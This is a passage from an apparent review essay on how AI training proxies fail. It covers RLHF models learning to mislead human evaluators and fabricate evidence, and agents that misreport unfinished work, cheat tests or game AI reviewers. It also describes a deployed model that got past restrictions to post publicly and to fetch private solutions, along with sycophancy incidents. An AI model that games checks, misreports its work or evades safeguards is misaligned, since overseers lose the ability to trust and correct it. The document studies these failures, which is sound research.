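| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Rise in overall approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. With two answers to choose from, random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the readers in the first column ended up doing worse than chance.

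Before RLHF, the model's faulty programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterward, they could pass all of an evaluator's tests, even though training had never used those tests. The programs had also become harder to read, which made evaluators rely on testing. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. When answering questions, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. One reader approved a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

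Wen and colleagues tested a probe that other researchers had built, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether its output is flawed. The probe had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code when it saw a trigger. Even an improved version did little better than chance on programs written by models trained with ordinary RLHF, which nobody had asked to mislead anyone. A tool that catches planted misbehavior may therefore miss failures that training produces unintentionally.

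### Time pressure and a faulty reward

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or 3,700 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read, but the readers had only three. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about people who cannot read everything they are judging. This is common, since people who rate chatbots in public may spend only a minute on it. Wen and colleagues did not test evaluators with more time, so we don't know how much more time would reduce the effect. Laziness doesn't explain the effect, since the readers used all three minutes whether the answers came from the model before or after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

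The reward also matters. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, correctness improved and approval of wrong outputs rose much less. On the question-answering task, the arguments became unconvincing and readers more often said they were unsure. The models had learned to persuade because the original reward differed from the goal.

That gap may have been unusually wide. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports "major bugs" in the original code that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims, though they did not repeat the human evaluations. They think the reported effects are "likely significantly inflated" but still consider the underlying risk plausible.

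The original paper's summary of its training data lists the specialized reward model's inputs as the question, the answer options, and the model's answer and argument, but not the passage. If that list is complete, the reward model couldn't check an argument against the passage and could reward only how convincing the argument sounded.

According to a reader's comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen defended the work by calling its setup realistic and also by describing it as a "model organism", a system that researchers build to display a fault so that they can study it. The commenter objected that the paper had presented its setup as ordinary training. The two defenses also support different conclusions. A model organism can show that a badly designed reward teaches a model to fool people, but not how often this happens in commercial training. The direction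 of the effect seems believable, but the percentages are poor guides to current products.

An earlier study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), found evidence in the same direction without training any model to exploit evaluators' weaknesses. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. By the researchers' count, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more.

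Ratings of overall quality also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may simply sound more confident, so the correlation doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings. In a separate set of ratings, refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to score a confident mistake above an honest refusal.

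*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. On the paper's Marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

### Work that looks finished

These experiments involved short answers, but current systems can work on a project for hours. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gives the most detailed account of how that changes the evaluator's job. Redwood Research published it in April 2026. In Greenblatt's experience, AI systems often exaggerate what they have done, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks, they also cheat without making it clear that they have. He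 thinks models are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it.

He calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking. A model that has it tries to look successful across many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of other aims. He sees it mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program can't easily check, and expects much less of it in ordinary software work where a person follows each step.

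In one case, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility, which made unfinished work sound like a design choice. In another case, a model ran a script to set up new computers, saw it fail, and reported that the task was done.

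A second AI model can review the work, and Greenblatt finds that this helps, especially in simple cases. But the reviewers have weaknesses of their own:

- A model that launches its own reviewer sometimes gives it instructions that lead to a gentler review.
- A misleading write-up can convince a reviewer, occasionally even one with instructions to look for the exact kind of cheating that took place.
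- Reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating when nobody has told them to look for it.
- A reviewer's rating may say little about real progress, partly because attempts that cheat look better and accomplish less.

Greenblatt doesn't think any of this is deliberate sabotage. He attributes it mainly to habits and something like motivated reasoning, which training produced by rewarding work that graders could not check properly. If he is right, this is largely a blind proxy failure, although he warns that stronger versions could develop into something more dangerous.

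Some of his evidence supports the hopeful view. When he asked a model directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. One model combined several solutions to a problem without pointing out that one of them was cheating, but told him so as soon as he asked. Failures like this are easy to expose by asking, whereas a scheming model would presumably answer falsely. But a user who sees a tidy list of completed steps may not think to ask.

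Greenblatt's forecasts also differ by type of task. For tasks as hard for future models as his were for the models he used, he gave about a 70% chance that within a year (by April 2027) the behavior would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that it would almost completely disappear in that time. He thought similar behavior would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual research on which experts often disagree.

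This is one expert's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt says his use probably makes the problems more common and more visible, because he often leaves groups of agents to work on their own on tasks near the limit of their abilities. He also says he is guessing about the models' motives and can't always tell misalignment from a lack of skill.

Anthropic's own assessments were much more favorable. Greenblatt says the reports Anthropic published with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would lead a reader to expect very well-aligned models. He quotes Anthropic as calling the later Claude Mythos Preview "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin" on nearly every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt had not tested that model but guessed that it was somewhat better than its predecessors.

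He attributes the disagreement partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic fitting its models to its own measures. He suspects that commercial incentives or other biases may explain some of the rest. If he is right about the first two, both Anthropic's figures and his complaints could be accurate, because a model can improve on every dimension the company measures while still exaggerating its results on work the measures don't cover. Users also give each new model harder work, so a fixed set of tests gradually stops covering the tasks where models fail most often.

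### When expert judges caught the failures

Evaluators with enough knowledge can still recognize poor work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

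They rejected both, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had handled the engineering well, but they had chosen data badly and drawn conclusions that did not follow from their experiments. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in a model's data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such method could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting a draft and found many of the same faults as the experts. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones and was too lenient, mostly returning a "weak reject". A separate AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues can't say how well the AI reviewers judge quality, because the reviewers saw only two papers, both bad, and might have rejected good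 ones too.

The agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of repairing the faults, and neither abandoned its approach and started again. Greenblatt similarly describes a model listing a missing piece of work as a known limitation instead of doing it. Both agents also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to a poor sense of how much an agent can do in an hour, whereas Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded models for stopping early. The behavior is easy to see, but the two explanations would require different repairs.

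The two accounts differ on cheating. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, which they defined narrowly as misrepresenting work to support a more compelling result. Instead, the agents dropped their more marketable claims in favor of negative findings. Helper agents invented or misreported results in five cases, but the agent in charge, which had instructions to double-check them, caught all five. The newer model, those instructions or the tasks may explain the difference between the accounts. Five runs are too few to tell, and they include two trial runs and a check with GPT-5.6 Sol that failed in similar ways.

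The judges in this study were also about as well prepared as judges can be, because they had spent months on the same questions. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that the papers were clearly poor anyway. Ordinary reviewers are much less reliable. When NeurIPS, a major AI conference, had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A company that wanted reviewers as good as the ones in this study would have to find people who had already researched the same questions.

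### What users notice and model judges miss

Users also know things that other evaluators don't, because they have a real problem and can see whether the answer solved it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps and whether a model acting as judge can recognize any improvement.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. In one example, they removed the condition from a command meant to delete inactive accounts from a database, so that it would delete every account. A model then revised each answer twice, once with simulated user feedback that explained the fix and once without. They repeated the comparison on 1,000 cases in which real users had complained. A strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged which revision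 was better.

| | Revisions by Gemini 3 Flash | Revisions by Qwen3-8B, a smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors fixed without feedback | 86.3% | 42.7% |
| Planted errors fixed with feedback | 95.6% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints resolved without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Real complaints resolved with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Judge chose the better revision, planted errors | 54.6% | 80.9% |
| Judge chose the better revision, real complaints | 34% | 54% |

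The last two rows cover only the cases where the revision with feedback solved the problem and the other did not. The judge could call a tie, which counted as a miss, so 34% does not mean it usually chose the worse answer. But a developer who relied on this judge might conclude that user feedback was worthless, as some earlier researchers did.

The judge could detect such errors. It chose the original answer over the corrupted copy at least 96% of the time when nothing else had changed. It had trouble when a model had rewritten the answers. Revisions made without feedback changed the style more, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge favored those changes over corrections to the content.

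They also found that models are worse at judging answers to problems they can't solve on their own. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it chose correctly 87.7% of the time on problems it could fix unaided, but 72.2% on problems it could fix only with feedback. A much stronger judge did better than the smaller model judging itself. On the smaller model's revisions of planted errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about 81% of the time and the smaller model about 68%.

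The results for planted errors are more trustworthy than those for real complaints. In both cases a model judge, this time shown the feedback, decided whether a revision had solved the problem. Its agreement with human checkers scored 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on real complaints, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

Users do not always give the most useful kind of feedback, either. When the simulated users said only that something was wrong, instead of explaining exactly what to fix, the gain shrank to between 3 and 10 percentage points. About half of the real complaints concerned personal preferences, for example when a user wanted a vegan recipe but had not said so at first.

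### Help for the evaluators

AI assistance is one way to keep evaluators from falling behind. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) presents a set of three AI agents that rates teaching videos on a scale from 1 to 5. Twelve experts first scored 12 videos on their own, then could revise their scores after seeing the AI's scores and reasons. With this help, their average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73.

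The researchers had also secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The experts were fairly good at telling these planted errors from sound scores, so they did not accept the AI's advice blindly. Their result was 0.77 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

The improvement in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. The person who decided on the correct scores had read the AI's comments first, so experts who moved toward the AI's view may have come closer to the "correct" score for that reason alone. The experts also got a second look at every video, and no group got a second look without AI help. The planted errors were ones an expert could confirm by watching the video, so they provide little evidence about advice that is wrong in a way the expert can't check.

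Another proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Wen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment reporting that a two-turn debate did not help people with hard reading questions, and others from 2023 and 2024 reporting that debate helped. They also point out that few studies had tested any kind of AI assistance on subtle, misleading errors, where evaluators most need help.

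Help from AI reviewers can also become less reliable with use, like any held-out measurement. Greenblatt combined special instructions with AI reviewers, using his own judgment to adapt the method to each problem, and estimates that he solved about 80% of one problem and half of another. But reviewers seemed to judge a project less accurately when the agents running it had used periodic reviews to decide what to do next.

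### Whether checking keeps pace

Better models make fewer mistakes, which can make up for weaker checking. Whether it does depends on the share of outputs that are both wrong and approved, which is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that evaluators miss. If a model is wrong 20% of the time and evaluators miss a fifth of its errors, 4% of its outputs are uncaught errors. If its successor is wrong only 10% of the time but evaluators miss half of its errors, that figure rises to 5%. Meanwhile, caught errors fall from 16% of outputs to 5%, so the new model looks much safer to the developer.

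In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the share of errors that evaluators missed grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6. To keep the number of unnoticed errors from rising, the models would have had to make between a third and two-fifths fewer errors overall, but they made hardly any fewer. If the training in these experiments was as faulty as the critics say, a commercial model would probably need a smaller reduction to keep that number from rising.

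How far evaluators fall behind depends on how hard work is to check compared with producing it. A solution to a set of equations or a program with thorough tests is much easier to check than to produce. Evaluators can keep up with a much more capable model on such work, because an answer is no harder to check when a more capable model produced it. Checking a research paper may take nearly as much expert knowledge as writing it. Experts can still catch failures, but only in as many papers as the developer can afford to have reviewed. On conceptual questions where experts disagree, there may be nobody who can show that a persuasive answer is wrong.

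Developers have commercial reasons to fix failures that customers can recognize, so the worst problems are likely to be concentrated in the work that is hardest to check. Greenblatt worries especially about safety research, because it includes many questions whose answers are hard to check and developers plan to hand much of it to AI systems.

For evaluators to keep seeing failures, AI assistance would have to improve as fast as the work it helps them judge, and none of these studies followed both over several generations of models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a judge did best when it was much stronger than the model it was judging. This is a concern for the newest models in particular, because a developer that has just trained its most capable model has no stronger one to judge it. Evaluators of that model will need some other advantage, such as more time, tests they can run, or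 knowledge of what happened when somebody used the answer.

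## Failures that appear only outside the tested range

An extremal failure does not occur until a system leaves the range where people checked the proxy, so until then even an evaluator who recognizes every bad result has no failure to find. A bridge that would collapse under a 40-ton truck seems sound as long as only cars cross it. Engineers can calculate in advance how much load the bridge will bear because they understand steel, but AI developers have no comparable theory of their systems and rely mostly on tests.

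Stronger optimization can push a system outside the tested range. Longer training, a larger model or a wider search can produce outputs that score higher than anything the developers examined. This happened when Gao and colleagues optimized a language model until its answers no longer resembled those their proxy had learned from. A system can also leave the range without further training if its situation changes. A chatbot that did well in short conversations may meet a user who talks to it for weeks. OpenAI had this problem with a long-running model whose failures earlier tests had missed.

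Developers can train a system a little harder, check the result and go back if necessary. They have less control over the situations it encounters, because users decide those once the product is on sale.

### Why the size of the step matters

Suppose a system's proxy score is *x*. Its true value equals *x* up to 10, and beyond that it equals *x* − (*x* − 10)²/2.

| Proxy score | True value | Gap |
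|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10.5 | 10.375 | 0.125 |
| 11 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 11.5 | 10.375 | 1.125 |
| 16 | −2 | 18 |

However many tests the developers run up to 10, they will find no gap between the proxy and the true value, and a proxy that was right everywhere would produce the same results. At 10.5 there is a small gap, but the true value is still rising and doesn't peak until 11.

Developers who move half a point at a time and measure the true value after each step will see it fall at 11.5. They can then return to 11, and will have lost only an eighth of a point for a short time. Developers who go straight from 10 to 16 lose 12 points at once, and they cannot try again if a negative value represents irreversible harm.

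Whether a step is small depends on how sharply the relation bends. Suppose the true value beyond 10 is *x* − *c*(*x* − 10)²/2, where *c* is the sharpness of the bend. The true value then peaks 1/*c* points past 10, and after a step of size *s* from 10 it is *cs*²/2 below *x*. In the table *c* is 1, so the jump from 10 to 16 is six times the distance to the peak. If *c* were 0.05, the peak would be at 30, and the same jump would raise the true value to 15.1.

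The developers can't know *c* beforehand, since all their data come from the straight part. They can estimate it from a small first step only if they can measure the true value precisely enough. A measurement that is often wrong by half a point would not reveal the gap at 10.5. Small steps also give no warning if the true value drops suddenly instead of gradually. If it dropped by 12 points as soon as *x* passed 10.2, a step to 10.5 would be about as harmful as the jump to 16.

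### Stopping before the true value falls

Developers often can't measure the true value after every step. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop training that uses only the proxy.

The agents live in small artificial worlds, such as grids, with a fixed list of states and actions. One can describe an agent's behavior by how often it takes each action in each state. All possible behaviors form a many-dimensional shape with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to a direction in which behavior can move. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees, moving toward the proxy raises both rewards at first. The agent's world limits what it can do, so it eventually reaches a side of the shape and has to turn and follow that side. The proxy still rises after the turn,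 but the true reward may start to fall. Further optimization brings more turns, each with the same risk.

In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. That figure depends on the worlds and rewards the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate of how often this happens in language models.

The stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The developers stop as soon as

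(gain in proxy reward) / (change in behavior) < sin θ × (fastest possible rate of gain).

If θ is 30 degrees, they stop when the proxy is rising at less than half the fastest possible rate. If θ is 10 degrees, they can continue until it is rising at about 17% of that rate. This is because the true reward is certain to rise only while θ plus the angle between the path and the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees, and the proxy rises more slowly as that angle grows.

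The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, which shows that people can sometimes avoid a failure that nobody has yet observed. But it is cautious, and it reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the size and type of world. It also fails if the real angle is larger than θ, and the result may then be as bad as with no rule.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgments or from how the proxy was learned. But the angle compares the two rewards over everything the agent could do, including things it has never done. So an estimate based on familiar behavior can be too low, for the same reason that ordinary tests miss extremal failures. Watching the proxy would not help in the worked example either, because the proxy rises as easily beyond 10 as below it.

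### Rare errors and strict selection

Stricter selection can also take a system outside the tested range, because it favors options with extreme scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the result depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. Like the earlier calculation, the paper treats the score as the true value plus an error, and for most of its results it assumes that the error is independent of the true value. Huge errors almost never occur with a normal distribution, but with a power law they are far more common, though still rare.

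| True value | Error | What happens to true value as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | It keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential (a thicker tail than the normal) | It rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law (a much thicker tail) | It rises, then falls back to the average for random choice |
| Power law | Power law | It depends on which tail is thicker |

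A simpler case shows why the average true value can fall when selection gets stricter. Suppose options have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each option's score equals its true value, except that one option in 1,000 gets ten extra points by accident. Keeping the top 10% gives an average true value of about 0.95, and keeping the top 3% raises it to about 0.97. Keeping only the top 0.1% gives 0.5, no better than choosing at random, because every option in that group has the accidental bonus. Developers who first checked 100 options at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding no options with the bonus.

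Even when score and true value are highly correlated, selecting only the highest-scoring options can backfire. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, when the error has a thick tail and the correlation is 0.9, keeping less than about the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. Keeping only the top 1%, which is roughly as selective as choosing the best of 100 answers, would require a correlation of about 0.99995 to be safe.

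As long as the error is independent of the true value, though, selection can't do worse than random choice on average, because a better option always has a better chance of reaching the threshold. Without independence, selection can do worse than random choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the true value falls forever, even though the error averages zero and varies by the same amount at every level of true value. In their case, the worst options have the most extreme errors. An engine's temperature sensor would have a similar fault if it melted and read "cool" only when the engine was dangerously hot.

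Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied such dependence further in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. In one example with a thick-tailed error, the true value falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the tail is thinner. A thick tail is therefore a reason for caution, but developers cannot predict the amount of harm from its thickness alone.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a system that creates its own new situations. A recommendation algorithm suggests content to a user whose tastes shift toward whatever they have already seen. The test used to choose an algorithm models the user's original tastes correctly but underestimates how much they will shift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the correlation between test scores and real scores was 0.8. The best candidate had a real score of 56,539, but the one with the highest test score had a real score of only 986.

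El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider this simple model compelling evidence about real products, but it shows why more old data might not help. Records of past users cannot include people whose tastes the new algorithm has changed, because it cannot change anyone's tastes until someone releases it.

### Abrupt changes in experiments

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained neural networks of different sizes on nine faulty proxies to test how sharply real systems change. The tasks were controlling traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a simulated patient and playing an Atari game.

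In one traffic task, a network controlled cars that were joining a highway. The goal was to keep journeys short, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged the cars, which slowed the other traffic a little, while larger networks stopped them on the ramp and left them there. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but the stranded cars made the average journey much longer.

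For five of the nine proxies, greater capability led to a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the true reward changed abruptly with network size. Pan and colleagues concluded that developers cannot rely on extending visible trends to foresee such failures. The proxy and the true reward were usually strongly and positively correlated even when these failures occurred, so a good correlation in early checks would not have ruled them out.

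The results also partly support the hopeful view. Four proxies caused no such fall. In the Atari game, larger networks flew better, which raised both rewards. Once the traffic network had changed its behavior, anyone who timed the journeys or looked at the ramp could have seen the problem.

Automatic detection was less reliable. Pan and colleagues tried to identify bad networks by comparing their actions with those of a smaller network that people had already checked. Every detector they tested scored below 60% on at least one task, where 50% is chance. The networks were small control programs. The researchers trained only a limited number of sizes, so a change that looks sudden might be more gradual across the sizes they skipped.

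### Similar tests on recent language models

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to earn high scores from an AI judge. They had given the judge a weakness, such as extra credit for answers that praised themselves. In all eight settings, the model did not exploit the weakness in the first 60 training steps. In six, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 and usually spread quickly afterward. In the other two, it did not appear during the experiment.

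A developer who checked for exploitation at step 60 would have found none. But exploitation tended to begin earlier when the favored feature was more strongly correlated with good answers in those first steps, so the correlation was an early clue. The researchers could measure it because they had planted the weakness and knew which feature to count.

Better information of this kind can make an abrupt change predictable. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs in which models could pass programming exercises by cheating. In one version, a model could write its own test function and get full marks for passing it. The researchers defined the onset of cheating as the first training step at which the model cheated in at least half of its attempts.

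The onset depended on how often a model cheated before training, the order of the exercises, the number of attempts at each one and the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. Deng and colleagues used ten runs of a small model to build a simulation of the process, then applied it to eight new training plans for a model nearly seven times larger. Its predictions of the typical onset were off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each plan. They also used the simulation to choose exercise orders that delayed the onset by 96.6% on average, compared with four ordinary orders.

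This is good evidence that small experiments can sometimes give warning of a change in a larger model. But Deng and colleagues knew both loopholes, could label each cheating attempt, and drew the exercises from the same pool throughout. A developer who has never seen a failure cannot label examples of it or simulate how it will spread.

Comparisons of finished models do not show that cheating simply rises with capability. In *SpecBench* (2026), nearly all the models did well on the tests they could see while programming, but stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on those tests and on held-out ones, though no model's gap was zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) also found that among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less.

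*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models and found that most of them cheated more as tasks got harder. Users give stronger models harder work, so a stronger model that cheats less on a fixed test may not cheat less in practice.

Training can also matter as much as size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports cheating rates on one benchmark of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning. The review treats the comparison as suggestive and does not infer a general effect of scale from differences between models. Such differences also can't show whether behavior changes abruptly. Testing that would require closely spaced versions trained in the same way.

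### Smooth progress and sudden failures

Google DeepMind bases its plan for artificial general intelligence partly on the assumption that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this assumption approximate continuity. If it holds, developers can test their safety methods as models improve and prepare for the abilities they expect next, without having to make those methods work for arbitrarily powerful systems.

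The plan allows for some surprises, as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. For example, a model should not go in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably, and a sudden gain should affect only a narrow ability. Google DeepMind reasons that a system with one new ability will usually lack others it needs to cause serious harm.

Much of its evidence concerns averages over many tasks. In one study, researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that went into the model. Individual tasks are less predictable, but Google DeepMind found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct. In two of them, GPT-3 on mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a reasoning test, computing power had increased by roughly ten times or more. Smaller increases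 might have revealed a more gradual change, as they do in the worked example.

This is fairly strong evidence about general ability, but a smooth average can hide an important jump. If a benchmark averages 100 abilities and one goes from 0% to 100%, the average rises by only one percentage point. The argument that other missing abilities will limit the harm also gets weaker as fewer of them are missing. Suppose a dangerous plan requires ten abilities. A system that has three gains little from a fourth, but a system that has nine can carry out the plan once it gains the tenth.

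Steady improvement can also rapidly change what a system can finish. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the system's success on each step is independent of the others.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

Some researchers argue that many apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring of this kind and disappear under a finer measure. Google DeepMind cites their work but acknowledges that the all-or-nothing result is often the one people care about. Researchers may also choose the finer measure only after they have seen a jump and know what to look for.

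Approximate continuity is also a claim about what systems *can* do, whereas many proxy failures concern what they *tend* to do. Stopping a car on a ramp takes little skill. The larger traffic networks learned to do it because it raised their reward, so their behavior could change suddenly even if their driving ability improved smoothly. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' model could write answers that praised themselves when asked, long before training made this a habit. Developers who want warning of such failures have to measure the behavior itself, or the conditions under which it is rewarded, as well as general ability.

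New abilities can appear without a new model. Google DeepMind notes that someone outside the company might find a better way to use a system already on the market, giving its users abilities that nobody has tested for safety.

Finally, the assumption concerns progress relative to research effort and computing power, not time. If AI systems take over much of AI research, monthly research effort could rise so quickly that progress looks sudden over time but remains smooth by this definition. Google DeepMind expects that safety work would then need a similar amount of help from AI. That help could speed up finding a failure's cause and designing a repair, but it would not shorten the wait for harms that take months or years to appear.

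## What the failures of deployed systems show

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers knew the right answers or had planted the failure themselves. Companies running real systems lack this knowledge, so their record shows how failures are discovered when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Companies have published enough about six cases from 2025 and 2026 to compare them. Only the first involved a product in public use. The other five began in training, tests or internal use, but in each a model acted outside the company without permission.

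| Case | Began | What revealed it | Time until the developer knew | Repair | Did it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | Early public use | 3 days | Return to the previous version | Too early to tell when OpenAI reported on it |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Date not published | Monitored internal use | Not published | Pause, new tests, more training and monitoring | Nothing serious in the first weeks |
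| Hugging Face | First sign May 12, 2026; attack July 11 | Security alert, after the victim had announced the breach | 69 days from the first sign, 9 from the attack | Isolation, monitoring, new training, rules for stopping | Yes, within days of a first repair |
| Medicare portal | June 18, 2026 | Review of old activity | 54 days | Technical help for the agencies affected | Yes, at Hugging Face, before anyone knew |
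| Anthropic's test breaches | January 2026 | Reviews of old transcripts | 3 to 7 months | Isolation, monitoring, new tests | Yes, in three more models before anyone knew |
| Google's test breaches | May 2026 | Google's testing partner | About 2 months | New testing procedures | No later case reported |

### Ratings that missed a flattering chatbot

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user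 ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favor agreeable answers.

The results of automated tests on the GPT-4o update generally looked good before release. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But this trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just started using as a reward in training, and a model that had learned to please users would probably do well on them. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while.

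Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favorable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

User approval therefore did not reveal the problem, as Wentworth would predict, but feedback that OpenAI had not trained the model on gave some warning. That warning was too vague for OpenAI to act on it over its quantitative results. Developers who keep a measurement out of training also need to decide in advance how bad a result would stop a release. Otherwise, they may explain away a bad result when everything else looks good.

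By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a small share of dissatisfied users could produce many complaints. OpenAI could also act before finding the exact cause, because it had an earlier version to restore.

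This is a good example of the quick repair the hopeful view predicts. However, users were reacting to a sudden change in a product they knew well. They would probably have found it harder to notice a fault that had been there from the start or that grew slightly with each update. OpenAI described the restored version as "more balanced", which does not mean it was free of sycophancy.

### A model that would not give up

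OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI had let some staff use a model that could work alone for very long periods. When earlier models met a restriction, they had usually stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying.

In one evaluation, the model worked on a task from a public contest and found a better way to train a small language model. It had been told to post the result only in OpenAI's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to post results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour getting past the restrictions that should have prevented this. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it and later used the method in their entries.

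In another case, the model saw that other systems had solved its problem and tried to get their private solutions from the evaluation's servers. It was open about this, telling the user and writing in its reasoning that it was working around a security check. Anyone reading the session could have seen what was wrong, but OpenAI's safeguards mostly judged one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable by itself.

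These were at least partly extremal failures. Tests made for models that give up quickly had revealed little about how a model that kept trying for hours would behave. OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained this one to remember them better. It added a monitor that followed whole sessions and could pause them.

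OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

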